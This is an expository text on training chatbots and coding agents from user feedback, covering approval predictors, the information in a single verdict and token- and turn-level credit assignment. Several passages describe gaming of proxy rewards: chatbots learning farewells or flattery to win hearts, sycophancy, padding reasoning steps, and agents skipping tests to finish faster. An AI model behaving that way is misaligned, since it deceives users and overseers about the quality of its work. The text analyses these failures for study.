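The farewells explain little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the heart rate. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation, where people may well value warmth for its own sake.

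Shorter conversations are another possible cause. Suppose users give one heart per 100 conversations, always at the end, and each conversation has ten replies. The heart rate is 1 in 1,000 replies. If the chatbot starts ending conversations after eight replies, the rate rises 25% to 1 in 800, even though users still give one heart per 100 conversations. The drop in follow-up questions makes this plausible. Counting hearts per conversation or per user would help rule it out.

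The experiment shows that training can get users to give more hearts, but it is weak evidence that they were more satisfied. The link between hearts and retention adds little support. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, the earlier analysis would imply an increase of only about 0.02% in the odds of retention. Han and colleagues report no retention results for the heart-trained versions, and warn that ending conversations unnecessarily may harm longer-term engagement.

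Hearts were a poor measure of a good answer, and this was a larger problem than any error in the reward model's predictions. The average predicted score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margins of error of the live results, so the model was still roughly right about hearts.

### Earlier chatbots trained for engagement

Two years earlier, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used a similar predictor at Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Without retraining the chatbot, they had it write four replies to each message and showed the user the one the predictor scored highest. The best systems increased average conversation length by up to 70%.

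The researchers compared reward models that predicted different reactions. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether the user would do both. Each ran for 30 days with a separate group of new users, and the table compares the results with those of a chatbot without a reward model.

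| Predicted reaction | Conversation length | Users retained on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The predictor that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking of the other two predictors is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that one kind of engagement may be a poor proxy for another. Retention is itself a commercial goal, and the study did not measure whether longer conversations were good for users.

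Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated, and predicting four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Predicting which replies would get at least two or three stars increased length by 9% to 10%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking top ratings. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a predictor that uses only text may attribute the effect of a slow server to the reply.

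### Later uses of approval predictors

Meta became more cautious about these predictors in a later product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained predictors for hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but found them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

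Users often waited for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up, so the predictor scored long answers above useful clarifying questions. Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues link this problem to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. Approval rates differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a predictor could score well just by identifying the use. Predictions also depended too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns.

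The team kept two predictors, one for whether the user would continue the conversation and one for whether they would give a thumbs-up, but used them only to help rank candidate answers for the chatbot to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The predictors therefore had much less influence than in Han and colleagues' work, though the difference is one of degree, since that work also included training on the best of several answers.

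Even the main reward could fail. In tests on user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in a live test. Unlike in the heart experiment, the predicted score and the live result moved in opposite directions. The team then aimed to keep this win rate below 65%, and the next three versions improved engagement again.

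Predictors seem to work better when many people judge the same text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used cases where advertisers had tested several texts with the same image and audience. Thousands of people had seen each text, so its click rate was a much steadier signal than one person's heart. A reward model trained to choose the better text in each pair was better at ranking similar texts than one trained to predict click rates directly. For context *x* and text *y*, the training reward was

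*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) − α × length(*y*).

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. The second term is the KL penalty, and the third discourages long texts, which the model otherwise tended to write. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the trained model raised click rates by 6.7% compared with one that only imitated good advertisements. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are still a proxy, because advertisers ultimately want sales.

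When direct feedback is plentiful, a predictor may be unnecessary. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on a reward model with training directly on users' reactions in a live video recommendation service. The reward model increased watch time by 0.54% and video views by 0.51%, while direct training increased them by 0.61% and 0.65%. The differences are small but favour direct training, which also avoids the predictor's errors. A chatbot that gets one heart per thousand messages has far less direct feedback to learn from.

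## How much one verdict teaches and how it is spread over tokens

A single yes or no carries little information, and the simplest training methods apply it equally to every token of the output. Both affect how many verdicts a model needs to learn anything useful.

### The most a verdict can carry

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. The unit is the bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If users accept a share *p* of outputs, the entropy of one verdict is

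H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Here −log₂ *p* is the information in a yes and −log₂(1 − *p*) is the information in a no. Entropy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, and it is the most information a model can gain from a verdict on average.

| Accept rate | Bits in a yes | Bits in a no | Average bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
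| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The last row matches the rate of hearts on Meta's chatbot. Feedback on a million of its messages carries at most about 11,400 bits, whereas feedback on a million code suggestions with a 25% accept rate carries up to 811,000. About 87% of the 11,400 bits come from the thousand messages with hearts, so Han and colleagues had good reason to favour those messages in their training data.

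### About one bit per episode

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that policy-gradient training absorbs roughly the same amount of information from each episode, regardless of the episode's length. Each update multiplies the gradient of log π by the advantage. The gradient depends only on the output and the model's weights, which are both fixed before the verdict arrives, so even if it contains billions of numbers, only the advantage adds information about what earns a reward. If the advantage can take *B* different values, an episode supplies at most log₂ *B* bits, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no verdict.

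If training supplies so few bits, a model shouldn't need many adjustable weights to store them. The company tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller added set, called an adapter. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At 1 bit per attempt, this supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, where every token is a target, small adapters fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

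The true number of bits was probably much lower. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that attempts at the same problem give overlapping information. If a problem has one right answer, *K* attempts can reveal only which of their answers is right, or that none is, so together they supply at most log₂(*K* + 1) bits. For 32 attempts the limit is about 5 bits, or 50,000 for the whole experiment.

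Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the information in one verdict with the number of tokens a model must write to get it. A hard reasoning problem can take over 10,000 tokens and a long software task perhaps a million, so reinforcement learning supplies less than 1 bit per 10,000 or per million tokens. Learning to predict existing text supplies about 3 bits per token for most of training. The gap is much smaller for code completion, where a 20-token suggestion with a 25% chance of acceptance supplies up to 0.04 bits per token.

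Weak models learn least from verdicts. If a model has a probability *p* of producing the right answer, showing it that answer supplies −log₂ *p* bits. At *p* = 0.1%, this is 10 bits, while a verdict on the model's own attempt averages 0.011 bits. When *p* is above 50%, the verdict supplies more. At 90%, it averages 0.47 bits, compared with 0.15 bits from the right answer. This supports the usual practice of training on demonstrations first and on feedback later.

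### Rare successes and partial scores

*sft v rl* also collects replies to the one-bit argument. Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The rarer success carries more information, about 20 bits compared with 3.3, but the model would need about a million attempts to find it, so the average per attempt is tiny. Ahmad Beirami adds that the information in a successful example depends on how rare success is, not on the example's length in tokens, so supervised learning doesn't have an advantage of one bit for every token.

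The limit also applies only when each episode gets a single yes or no. A separate yes or no for each of *T* tokens could provide up to *T* bits. In a code editor, a programmer's edits provide some of this extra information by showing which tokens were wrong. Thinking Machines says that its limit may apply only to policy gradients, and that a system that also learned to predict its observations could learn more from each episode.

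### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often improves language models quickly despite this shortage of information, probably because the few bits are about success at the task. A worked solution contains many more bits, but much of this information is about wording and layout, and nothing marks the parts that matter.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems while adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning raised its score from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. These results show that a tiny, well-aimed change can greatly improve a model's use of abilities it already has, not that 26 bytes can hold much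 mathematics. The model could already solve most of the problems, and Morris and colleagues note that it may have seen similar ones in its original training.

In that experiment, the reward was correct because it compared the model's answer with the known one. A user's reaction is less reliable. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and users approve 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A verdict then has an entropy of 0.93 bits, but it removes only 0.21 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer was good. The other 0.72 bits come from everything else that affects approval, such as the user's mood or the answer's tone.

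Averaging removes the random part of these influences but not the systematic part, such as the link between hearts and farewells on Meta's chatbot. If adjusting 13 parameters can raise a maths score by 15 points, learning a habit as simple as saying goodbye probably also requires only a tiny change. Reinforcement learning can therefore learn users' biases as efficiently as their good judgment.

### One wrong token

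Suppose a coding assistant suggests `total = price + quantity` to a programmer who needs to multiply the two numbers. The line has six tokens, counting the line break, and only the plus sign is wrong. The programmer ignores the suggestion, so with a baseline of 0.30, the suggestion's advantage is −0.30.

All six tokens get this advantage because an output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose the plus sign had a probability of 50% and each of the other tokens had a probability of 90%. If a separate weight controls each token and the step size is 0.1, the update lowers the plus sign's probability to 49.6% and each of the others to 89.97%.

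The correct tokens lose less probability because the model was more confident about them. If `quantity` had also started at 50%, its probability would have fallen as far as the plus sign's, even though it is correct.

Averaging over many suggestions can still isolate the mistake. Suppose the assistant offers this line to 100 programmers, half the time with a plus sign and half with a multiplication sign. They accept 10% of the lines with a plus sign and 50% of those with a multiplication sign.

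| Token | Suggestions containing it | Accepted | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| `*` | 50 | 25 | +10 |
| `+` | 50 | 5 | −10 |
| `price` | 100 | 30 | 0 |

For `price`, the 30 acceptances contribute +21 and the 70 rejections contribute −21, so the total is zero. Only the two operators get a consistent push, although no programmer said which token was wrong.

This works only if the model varies its output. If it always wrote a plus sign, there would be nothing to compare, and it could only learn to make fewer suggestions in that context. Averaging also can't separate choices that always occur together. If the model added a comment whenever it wrote a multiplication sign, the comment would get the same credit as the sign.

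### How many verdicts averaging takes

Suppose half of all outputs contain a particular choice, users accept about 40% of outputs overall, and the choice changes the accept rate by *d*. With *n* verdicts, each half gets *n*/2, and the variance of a single verdict is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The measured difference in accept rate between the halves has a *standard error*, the typical size of a chance error, of √(0.96/*n*). For *d* to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, *n* must be 3.84/*d*².

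| Change in accept rate | Verdicts needed | Time at 1,000 verdicts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 96 | 2.3 hours |
| 2 points | 9,600 | About 10 days |
| 0.2 points | 960,000 | 2.6 years |

Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many verdicts. This matters for long outputs, because each choice usually has less influence on the verdict.

These figures are optimistic. With this many verdicts, a real effect would still fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. If only 1% of outputs contained the choice, detecting a 2-point effect would take about 240,000 verdicts instead of 9,600. If we tested 1,000 irrelevant choices separately, about 45 would pass the threshold by chance. Training doesn't involve such tests, but these chance differences still add noise to the weights.

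Cursor's suggestion model handles enough requests to learn about small effects in common situations. Developers of a product with 1,000 verdicts a day can't wait 2.6 years, and their model would change many times in that period, making the early verdicts stale. They need methods that learn more from each verdict.

### Removing predictable variation

A baseline reduces noise, though it doesn't distinguish between tokens. If an accept earns a reward of 1 and a reject earns 0, the average squared reward equals the accept rate, *p*. Subtracting *p* from every reward lowers this average to *p*(1 − *p*). The reduction is 90% when users accept 90% of outputs, but only 0.1% for a signal as rare as Meta's hearts.

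A baseline that depends on the context can reduce variance further. In the earlier example, users accepted 90% of closing brackets and 10% of difficult functions. If the two are equally common, subtracting the overall rate of 50% leaves a variance of 0.25. Subtracting each group's own rate leaves 0.09, so the same precision takes roughly 64% fewer verdicts.

### A prediction after every token

A *value function*, also called a *critic*, is a network that predicts the final reward from the text written so far. If the prediction changes after a token, the size of the change shows how much that token helped or hurt. With the accept rates from the example, an accurate critic would make these predictions for the line with the plus sign:

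| Text so far | Expected reward | Advantage of the newest token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | – |
| `total = price` | 0.30 | 0 |
| `total = price +` | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| `total = price + quantity` | 0.10 | 0 |

When the programmer rejects the line, the reward is 0, which is 0.10 below the last prediction. The standard formula assigns this difference to the last token, here the line break, although no token caused it. One programmer in ten accepts the line, which gives the line break +0.90, so its average over all ten is zero. The plus sign is the only token with a consistent penalty.

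A critic can learn from one verdict per output because it pools verdicts on many different outputs, but its predictions have to be accurate. A setting called λ controls how much training relies on them. At λ = 0, each token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction, as in the table. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the prediction before that token, so the critic serves only as a baseline. For the rejected line, `price` would then get −0.30 and `quantity` −0.10, even though both tokens are correct.

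### Letting the critic compare attempts

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that critics for language models are often too inaccurate to assign credit to individual tokens. A critic must infer what earns the reward and what the model is likely to write next, but a partial answer gives little information about either. They therefore show the critic other attempts at the same problem, each labelled right or wrong. These attempts indicate how hard the problem is for the model, which answers succeed, and where attempts tend to go wrong.

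The researchers had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 32 attempts at each maths problem and trained the critic on the results. When predicting the outcome of one attempt, the critic could use the other attempts but not that attempt's own result. Otherwise it could repeat that result at every token. When the researchers tested a critic that was given the result, its training error fell to zero, but its token-by-token predictions were useless.

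To measure accuracy, they stopped 16 attempts at nine points each and had the model finish from each point eight times. They used the share of successful continuations as their estimate of the correct prediction. In the middle third of the attempts, an ordinary critic had an average squared error of 0.29, which is worse than always predicting 0.5, since that gives an error of at most 0.25. Letting the critic see other attempts reduced the error to 0.12 in the middle third, from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third, and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last. Some of the remaining error must come from the measurement, since eight continuations give only a rough average.

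Manvi and colleagues then used the critic to train the model on one attempt at each of 1,024 problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.48 | 72.35 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 |
| Ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 |
| Ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 |
| Critic that sees other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 |
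| Critic that sees other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 |

This is strong evidence that the gain came from token-level credit. The large gain appeared only when the critic's predictions were accurate and λ was 0. The better critic made almost no difference when it served mainly as a baseline, and relying fully on the ordinary critic gave little or no improvement over the untrained model.

The method needs more grading than the figure of 1,024 attempts suggests, because the critic also used up to 31 other graded attempts at each problem, which a live user can't provide. A product could instead show the critic other users' verdicts in similar contexts, though Manvi and colleagues did not test this. They tested one small model on math problems, with a critic that stayed fixed while the model trained.

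### Dividing up the final reward

*Reward redistribution* splits the final reward into smaller rewards for parts of the output. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, traces the idea to RUDDER, a method from 2019. RUDDER predicts the final reward from each partial sequence and rewards each step by the change in the prediction. This is the same arithmetic as for a critic at λ = 0, but the step rewards replace the original reward.

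A later method, RED, fits a simple linear model to an existing reward model's internal activations to estimate how much each token contributed to the overall score. Zhang reports that training with these estimates worked better than giving every token equal credit. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) takes a similar approach with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Adding the resulting token rewards to GRPO helped most on competition-level problems, where one faulty step can ruin a long solution.

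Other methods measure what happens when part of an answer is missing. SPRO hides one reasoning step and measures how much the chance of a correct answer falls. SCAR uses *Shapley values*, which average a segment's contribution over every order in which the segments could be added. Calculating them exactly for ten segments requires scores for 1,024 combinations, so SCAR estimates them from a sample.

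Scoring individual steps can give a model new ways to earn reward without improving the answer. If training adds up the scores of all future steps, the model can gain by writing safe steps that contribute nothing. Zhang describes PURE, a method that uses the lowest future score instead, so good steps can't compensate for a bad one.

Redistribution also preserves any bias the reward model has. If developers applied RED to Meta's predictor of hearts, it would probably assign much of the reward for a farewell to the words "Bye! Sending Love!" The credit would be accurate, because those words raise the predicted chance of a heart, but the chatbot might then learn to overuse them even faster.

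### Trying again from the middle

*Resampling* estimates the expected reward at a point in an answer by having the model continue from there several times. VinePPO uses this method instead of a learned critic. If six of eight continuations succeed when started just before a token, and two of eight succeed when started just after it, that token probably made the answer worse. Zhang says that VinePPO improved on ordinary PPO in mathematical tests.

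Estimating the success rate after every token takes a lot of computation. With eight tries per token, a 500-token answer requires 4,000 continuations. The estimates are also imprecise. When the true success rate is near 50%, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 percentage points takes 50 tries per token, or 25,000 continuations for the whole answer.

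Resampling at fewer points takes less compute. SPO divides a solution into segments and estimates the expected reward only at the boundaries between them. *ProbePO* (2026) selects a few points without using the reward, resamples from them, and adjusts the credit for the segments between them. The adjustments cancel out over the whole answer, so its average advantage stays the same as in GRPO. For example, if the average is −0.30 and resampling shows that the mistake is in the second half, the first half might get −0.10 and the second −0.50.

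Resampling can also be used to train a model that scores steps. Math-Shepherd labels a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer, then trains a process reward model on those labels. The trained model can score a new solution without sampling more continuations.

### What works with one live verdict

Zhang identifies three conditions that help many of these methods. The text so far must contain what is needed to continue, the system must be able to restart from a chosen point, and something must be able to check the outcome. A chatbot's answer usually nearly meets the first two. It fails the third because the user has judged only the answer they saw, not the continuations the model might have written.

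| Method | What it needs | Works with one user verdict per output? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Verdicts in similar contexts | Yes |
| Ordinary critic | Verdicts on many different outputs | Yes |
| Critic that sees other attempts | Several judged attempts at the same request | No |
| Redistribution with a reward model | A trained predictor of approval | Yes |
| Resampling | Judged continuations from several points | No |

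A predictor of approval could score the missing attempts in the two methods marked "No". However, it would have to distinguish between continuations that share most of their text, and Han and colleagues' main test of their heart predictor did not measure that ability.

The published results don't show which method is best, and Zhang declines to rank them because the studies use different models, data and computing budgets. Of the 15 reasoning papers that Zhang's survey examined in detail, only one reported repeated training runs, so some of the reported gains may be due to chance. Nobody has systematically compared making many attempts with equal credit for every token to making fewer attempts with more precise credit. Zhang expects precise credit to become more worthwhile as outputs get longer.

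This is plausible because averaging needs many verdicts. For a twelve-token code suggestion in a product with millions of verdicts a day, equal credit with a good baseline is probably adequate. A critic or redistribution method can help much more for a 500-token chat answer in a product where only one message in a thousand gets a heart.

Zhang describes credit assignment under uncertain rewards, such as user satisfaction, as largely unsolved, and suggests giving more weight to credit when the reward model is confident. This could reduce the noise from ambiguous reactions, but it would not correct a bias that users share. If users reliably approve of flattery, a good reward model will predict that approval confidently, and a precise credit assignment method will give the credit to the flattering words.

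## Credit over long tasks, late reactions and follow-up messages

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug that makes an online shop charge tax twice on discounted orders. The agent takes 40 *turns*, each consisting of one action, such as a search or an edit, and its result. At turn 15 it fixes the bug by deleting a duplicate calculation from `discounts.py`. At turn 22 it changes a rounding function that the shop's invoices use. The next day, the programmer notices that the invoices are a cent off and undoes all the changes.

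The simplest training methods would give all 40 turns, including turn 15, the same negative advantage. Another attempt might spend 30 turns in the wrong files and find the cause by accident. If the programmer accepted that result, training would encourage the useless searches as well.

Longer tasks make this worse. If each turn has a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, only 45% of 40-turn attempts succeed, yet about 96% of the turns in the failed attempts contain no such mistake. Zhang says an agent's task typically takes from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one setup for fixing real software bugs that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

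A training system has to establish that the agent's work caused the programmer's reaction, and which piece of work the reaction was about, before it penalizes turn 22.

### Reactions with other causes

The programmer might have undone the changes because the shop had decided to stop offering discounts. If such decisions are unrelated to what the agent did, they slow learning but don't bias it.

Follow-up messages are easy to misread in this way. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to individual users based on their past conversations, assumes that users who give feedback are, on average, trying to get a more satisfying response, but warns that a follow-up may advance the task instead of revising it, and that the user's goals may change. For example, "Now do the same for gift cards" probably means that the tax fix worked, but a system that treats every request for changes as a complaint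 would penalise the agent for that fix.

Response speed is harder to separate from quality. When Jackson and colleagues tested a version of Composer trained on user reactions, users kept more of its edits and sent fewer dissatisfied messages, and its response time fell by 10.3%. The experiment compared two complete versions, so some of the improvement may have come from the shorter wait. An agent can also finish sooner by skipping software tests, so if impatient users approve of fast work, training could teach it to test less.

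The interface also affects users' verdicts. A change to GitHub's editor reduced dismissals even though the model stayed the same. Comparing only verdicts from the same version of the interface, with similar waiting times, would remove some of these influences.

More logs can't always show whether an action helped. Suppose the agent restarts a test server in half of its tasks, and programmers accept the result of every task. The log doesn't record that the server was overloaded in exactly the tasks where the agent restarted it. The restarts may have rescued those tasks and would have made no difference in the others, or they may have made no difference in those tasks and would have ruined the others. Restarting helps on average in the first case and harms in the second, but the logs are identical. Zhang uses a construction of this kind to prove that text logs can be insufficient to determine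 even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. Restoring the same starting state and trying the task with and without the restart would resolve this, which is possible with a simulated server but not with a programmer who has already reacted.

### Which output a late reaction is about

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), an early study of delayed feedback, dealt with delays of less than a second. It introduced TAMER, a system in which a human trainer watches an agent play a simple game and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer already considers an action's later consequences, so the system only has to work out which recent action the trainer meant.

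One of their two tests was Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. It takes an action about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge individually. TAMER assumed that each key press referred to a single action and came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after it, with every delay in that range equally likely. It then gave each recent action credit equal to the probability that it was the one the trainer meant. If the key press came just as an action ended, the credit would be:

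| Time before the key press | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

The agent compared the trainer's signal with its prediction for this weighted mix of actions, and used the error to update the prediction. If the trainer pressed nothing, the agent made no update, because the trainer might have looked away or been satisfied. Some code editors instead count an ignored suggestion as a rejection.

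Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, which on average did better over 20 attempts than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the game's own reward. The study didn't test TAMER on this task without spreading the credit, so it is unclear how much spreading it contributed. Later evidence suggests that ignoring delays can hurt learning. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding simulated human feedback directly to the reward helped an agent learn a maze, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the feedback arrived late.

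TAMER's solution doesn't work for the programmer, who reacted a day later, because spreading the blame over the most recent actions would punish the agent's final summary. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results to future work. A coding product can do better by recording which turn wrote each line. It can then trace the rejection to turn 22 if the programmer restores only the rounding function, but it can't single out a turn if they undo everything.

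Late reactions can also be more reliable. Kongsilp suggests learning from consequences such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, which can reveal failures that the customer couldn't see at the time. People also don't return items or cancel bookings to be polite, as they might when they send a thank-you message. Kongsilp has not tested the idea over long periods, and it requires waiting. If the coding product had closed its record an hour after the agent finished, it would have logged the broken invoices as accepted work.

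### Giving each turn its own credit

After the system matches a verdict to an attempt, it still has to divide the credit among the turns. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching through documents. The method needs training questions with short, known answers. For the shop, the question could be which file adds the tax a second time, and the answer is `discounts.py`.

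After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and TRACE measures how probable the correct answer has become. It averages −log(probability) over the answer's tokens and adds 0.1. The result is the remaining gap, *d*, which shrinks as the evidence accumulates. The credit for a turn is

log(*d* before the turn / *d* after the turn).

A turn that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. The table shows four early turns with invented gaps.

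| Turn | Gap afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | – |
| Search the code for "tax" | 2.0 | +0.69 |
| Repeat the search | 2.0 | 0 |
| Open `discounts.py` | 0.5 | +1.39 |
| Read an outdated comment that blames another file | 1.0 | −0.69 |

The credits add up to log(4.0/1.0) = 1.39. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent can't get more credit by adding pointless turns.

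This version undervalues a search whose benefit appears only when the agent opens one of the results. Tao and colleagues therefore average each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The repeated search now gets +0.27 because a useful turn follows it. This weakens the protection against padding, which they accept in order to credit delayed benefits. In their tests, a moderate look-ahead worked best, and the longest one they tried did worse than using no turn credit.

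TRACE then multiplies the turn's credit by 0.2 and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. Turns near the end also get an extra share of the final outcome. With the look-ahead, the first search has a credit of +0.65. If the attempt failed and had an advantage of −0.50, the total for that search would be −0.37. Training would still discourage it, but less than a useless turn. When every attempt at a question fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but TRACE can still reward the turns that made progress.

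BrowseComp-Plus is a set of questions that require many searches in a fixed collection of documents. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 7.2% of them correctly before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. TRACE also beat GRPO for both models on three benchmarks that use the open web. The tests of individual design choices used single training runs, so small differences in their results mean little.

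TRACE could help the agent find the faulty file, but not judge the repair. Turn 22 came after the agent had identified `discounts.py`, so it might barely change the probability of that answer and would get almost no blame of its own. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit changes to several files or requests where the right result depends on a user's unstated preferences.

*How Much, Then Where* is more general. It predicts the final reward after every action and credits each action with the change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction for the shop task starts at 0.40, rises to 0.80 when the agent fixes the tax, falls to 0.10 when it changes the rounding function, and ends at 0 with the rejection. If nothing else changes the prediction, the credits are +0.40 for turn 15, −0.70 for turn 22 and −0.10 for the last turn. They add up to −0.40, which is the reward of 0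 minus the baseline of 0.40. The total stays correct even if the intermediate predictions are wrong, but then the credit goes to the wrong turns.

The method, FACTOR, also keeps long actions from dominating by averaging over the tokens within each action first. Averaging over all tokens at once would make a 500-token edit count 100 times as much as a 5-token command with the same credit. The paper compares FACTOR with SERL, an earlier method that gives every action the same overall credit and then adjusts it for individual tokens.

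| Test | GRPO | SERL | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 75.4% | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.3% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 35.5% | 44.7% | 48.9% |

These are averages of three training runs. Going back to equal credit for every action lowered FACTOR's results by 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points, so the action-level credit accounts for much of its lead over SERL. But the credits had the same sign as a more careful estimate for only 84.2% of actions, so roughly one action in six may have had the wrong sign, although that estimate was itself noisy.

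Both methods learn from automatic checks of the outcome, not from user verdicts. FACTOR also trains its predictor by resampling from intermediate points, which required 3.5 times as many interactions with the simulated environment as SERL. The programmer can't judge all the extra endings, so a product would need a predictor trained on past users' verdicts. That predictor would learn to score changes to shared functions lower only if earlier users had noticed the damage and rejected the work.

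### What words and edits can locate

If the programmer writes "The tax is right now, but the invoices are a cent off," the message provides much of the information needed for credit assignment. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much such information can help in an idealised problem, where the learner must find the right sequence of *L* steps with *S* options at each. The last column of the table uses five steps and ten options.

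| Feedback | Learning difficulty grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | *S*^*L* | 100,000 |
| Which step went wrong first | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| The correction for that step | *L* | 5 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 1 |

The numbers illustrate how the difficulty scales, but they shouldn't be read as estimates of how many attempts a real agent would need. A trained model already assigns low probability to most bad options, so it starts with a large advantage over this learner. The theory also assumes that the feedback is unbiased and that the learner can interpret it. Still, it shows why telling the learner where a mistake is can help far more than another yes or no.

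One way to find that location is to compare the probability the model gives each token of its output with and without the user's reply in context, as *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does. If the complaint about invoices lowers the probability of a token in the rounding edit from 50% to 5%, the token's score is log(0.05/0.50) = −2.3. A token whose probability stays the same gets 0. This method can pinpoint the tokens that caused the complaint, but only if the model's predictions reflect the rounding function's effect on the invoices. Otherwise, the complaint may lower the probability of the tax fix instead.

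Cursor used a related method to train its coding agent Composer 2.5. Cursor writes a short hint for a turn where the agent could have done better and inserts it at that point in the transcript. The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. An additional loss moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. In Cursor's example, the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and carries on. The hint lists the available tools, which makes the teacher less likely to call the invalid tool and more likely to call a valid one.

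For turn 22, the hint might be "The invoices also use this function, so change only the discount code." Such a hint is hard to write because someone or something has to connect the complaint about invoices to the right edit, whereas an error message identifies a missing tool automatically. A hint at the wrong turn would teach the agent to avoid a good action. Cursor says it applied the method to behaviour ranging from coding style to communication, but doesn't explain how it chose the turns or wrote the hints, or say that they came from users' messages. The method is promising, but its benefit is unproven because Cursor published no separate measurement of the hints' effect and Composer 2.5 had many other changes, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

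A user's later edits can show what the model should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained the code-completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy on what programmers eventually wrote. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system saves the code before and after the cursor. It tracks the text between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then extracts that text. A second language model, the teacher, trims it to the part the programmer needed when the suggestion was requested. The completion model then learns to produce that part by ordinary imitation.

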